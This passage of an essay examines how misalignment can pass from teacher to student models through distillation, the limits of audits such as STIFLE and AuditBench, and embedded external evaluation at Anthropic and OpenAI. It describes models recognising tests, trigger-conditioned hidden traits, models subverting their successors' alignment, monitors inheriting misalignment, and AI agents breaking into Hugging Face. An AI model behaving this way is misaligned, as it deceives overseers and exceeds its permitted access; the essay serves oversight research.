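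The researchers argue that a trait too erratic for their method to find is mostly harmless, since student models would not reliably inherit it. This seems too optimistic. A behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger could do great damage while being almost undetectable otherwise, and the researchers leave such conditional traits for future work. All their results also come from one fairly small model, trained with adapters.

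STIFLE also depends on provenance, because an auditor has to know that several datasets came from the same teacher and have the weights the students started from. A company that distils its own models should have both if it kept records, but a university group that downloads a single dataset of unknown origin has neither.

### What audits can miss

Outside evaluators have often tested models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, partly because companies use new models internally long before the public can. By the time of testing, a misaligned model might already have corrupted its successor. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, also points out that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test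 weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Developers increasingly use one model to monitor another, and the transfer of unsafe behaviour could undermine this too. Prasanna and colleagues warn that a trusted model would be especially dangerous as a monitor if it had inherited a suspect model's misalignment without anyone noticing. A company might well build its monitor by distilling the model it wants to watch, because this is a cheap way to get a capable monitor. It would then have to test the monitor as carefully as any other distilled model.

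Human auditors also run out of time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

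A passed audit means that particular people, with particular access, did not find a fault. Its value as evidence depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed, and audits of real models seldom include an estimate of that. AuditBench is useful because researchers know which of its models contain secrets and can count how many an audit misses.

### Who evaluates from outside

Outside evaluators can find problems when a developer gives them access. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research non-profits, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company said it had repaired the flaws that affected its working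 safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators could watch models develop during training and speak directly to staff. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

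By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

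Training data are not among the exclusions that NDTV lists, so METR can probably find out which models helped to train the newest one, if it decides to study that. The public is unlikely to see the underlying records and will have to rely on METR's conclusions, because Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what the company keeps private for commercial reasons.

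OpenAI announced its own programme in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four research organisations, METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The company's description, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes training data, source code and model checkpoints (copies saved during training) in the material assessors can be given. Assessors get them only "based on what each evaluation needs".

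Apollo Research's part comes closest to the subject of transfer. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining, among other things, whether models try to subvert the alignment of their successors. This could include deliberate transfer through training data that a model writes for its successor. An investigation that looks for attempts at subversion could easily miss accidental transfer, because it involves no such attempt.

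Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Both criticisms seem fair, but Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work, so readers should at least be able to tell if it could not see the data it needed.

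Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says it covers independent assessments of safety controls. An auditor of controls might ask whether a company has a procedure for testing teacher models, which would be useful but falls well short of examining the models themselves.

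Legislation could require what these companies have volunteered to do. The Decoder lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state transparency bills Anthropic has backed, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer considers such bills enough. A transparency rule would help trace how unsafe behaviour passes between models only if developers had to disclose which models produced their training data. Amodei wants compulsory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas, including loss of control over AI systems, and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. Inherited misalignment would plausibly count as a loss-of-control risk. But he compares the tests to the inspection of aircraft before they enter service, and testing a finished model in this way would have the same limits as any other test of the student model.

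The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the type and origin of their training data and how they curated it, and regulators can ask to see this documentation. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk. The documentation could help a regulator trace a teacher model's influence, although knowing which model was the teacher does not reveal whether it was misaligned.

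### When the advice offsets the risk of publishing

Advice at the end of a paper reduces the harm from publishing it only if somebody can follow that advice and the recommended check would catch the kind of transfer the paper describes. Prasanna and colleagues meet this standard fairly well. Their audit is the main result of half the paper, they report where it fails, and a company that keeps earlier versions of its models could try it immediately. König and colleagues' advice to test student models with harmful requests also meets the standard, since that test revealed the worst of their own student models.

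Askin and colleagues' closing advice is weaker than their experiments. In their impact statement, they call for "careful control, filtering, monitoring, and independent evaluation", but do not say who should examine what. Filtering failed to stop transfer in the run where they used it, and they did not test independent evaluation. They could have used their results to tell readers which tasks to test first.

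A call for independent evaluation does the least to offset the risk, because the researchers who make it usually cannot arrange the evaluation themselves. The developer decides who gets access and what they may see. Only a few very large companies give outside evaluators the kind of access METR and Apollo have. Small companies and university groups that fine-tune open models have no outside team to evaluate their work, so a paper that relies on outside evaluators does not help them, even though they may be more exposed to accidental transfer.

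They can find out which model produced their data and avoid data from an untested close relative of their own model. They need no special access to do this when the dataset's publisher names the teacher. Researchers who release datasets could make this easier by always naming every model involved, including any that only scored the text.

Checking provenance helps less against a deliberate attack, because an attacker can lie about where a dataset came from. Developers can refuse data of uncertain origin, but for many small groups that would rule out much of what they use. Those groups would have to rely on testing the student model. If a paper reports a behaviour designed to stay hidden in tests, recommending more tests cannot offset the risk of publishing it.
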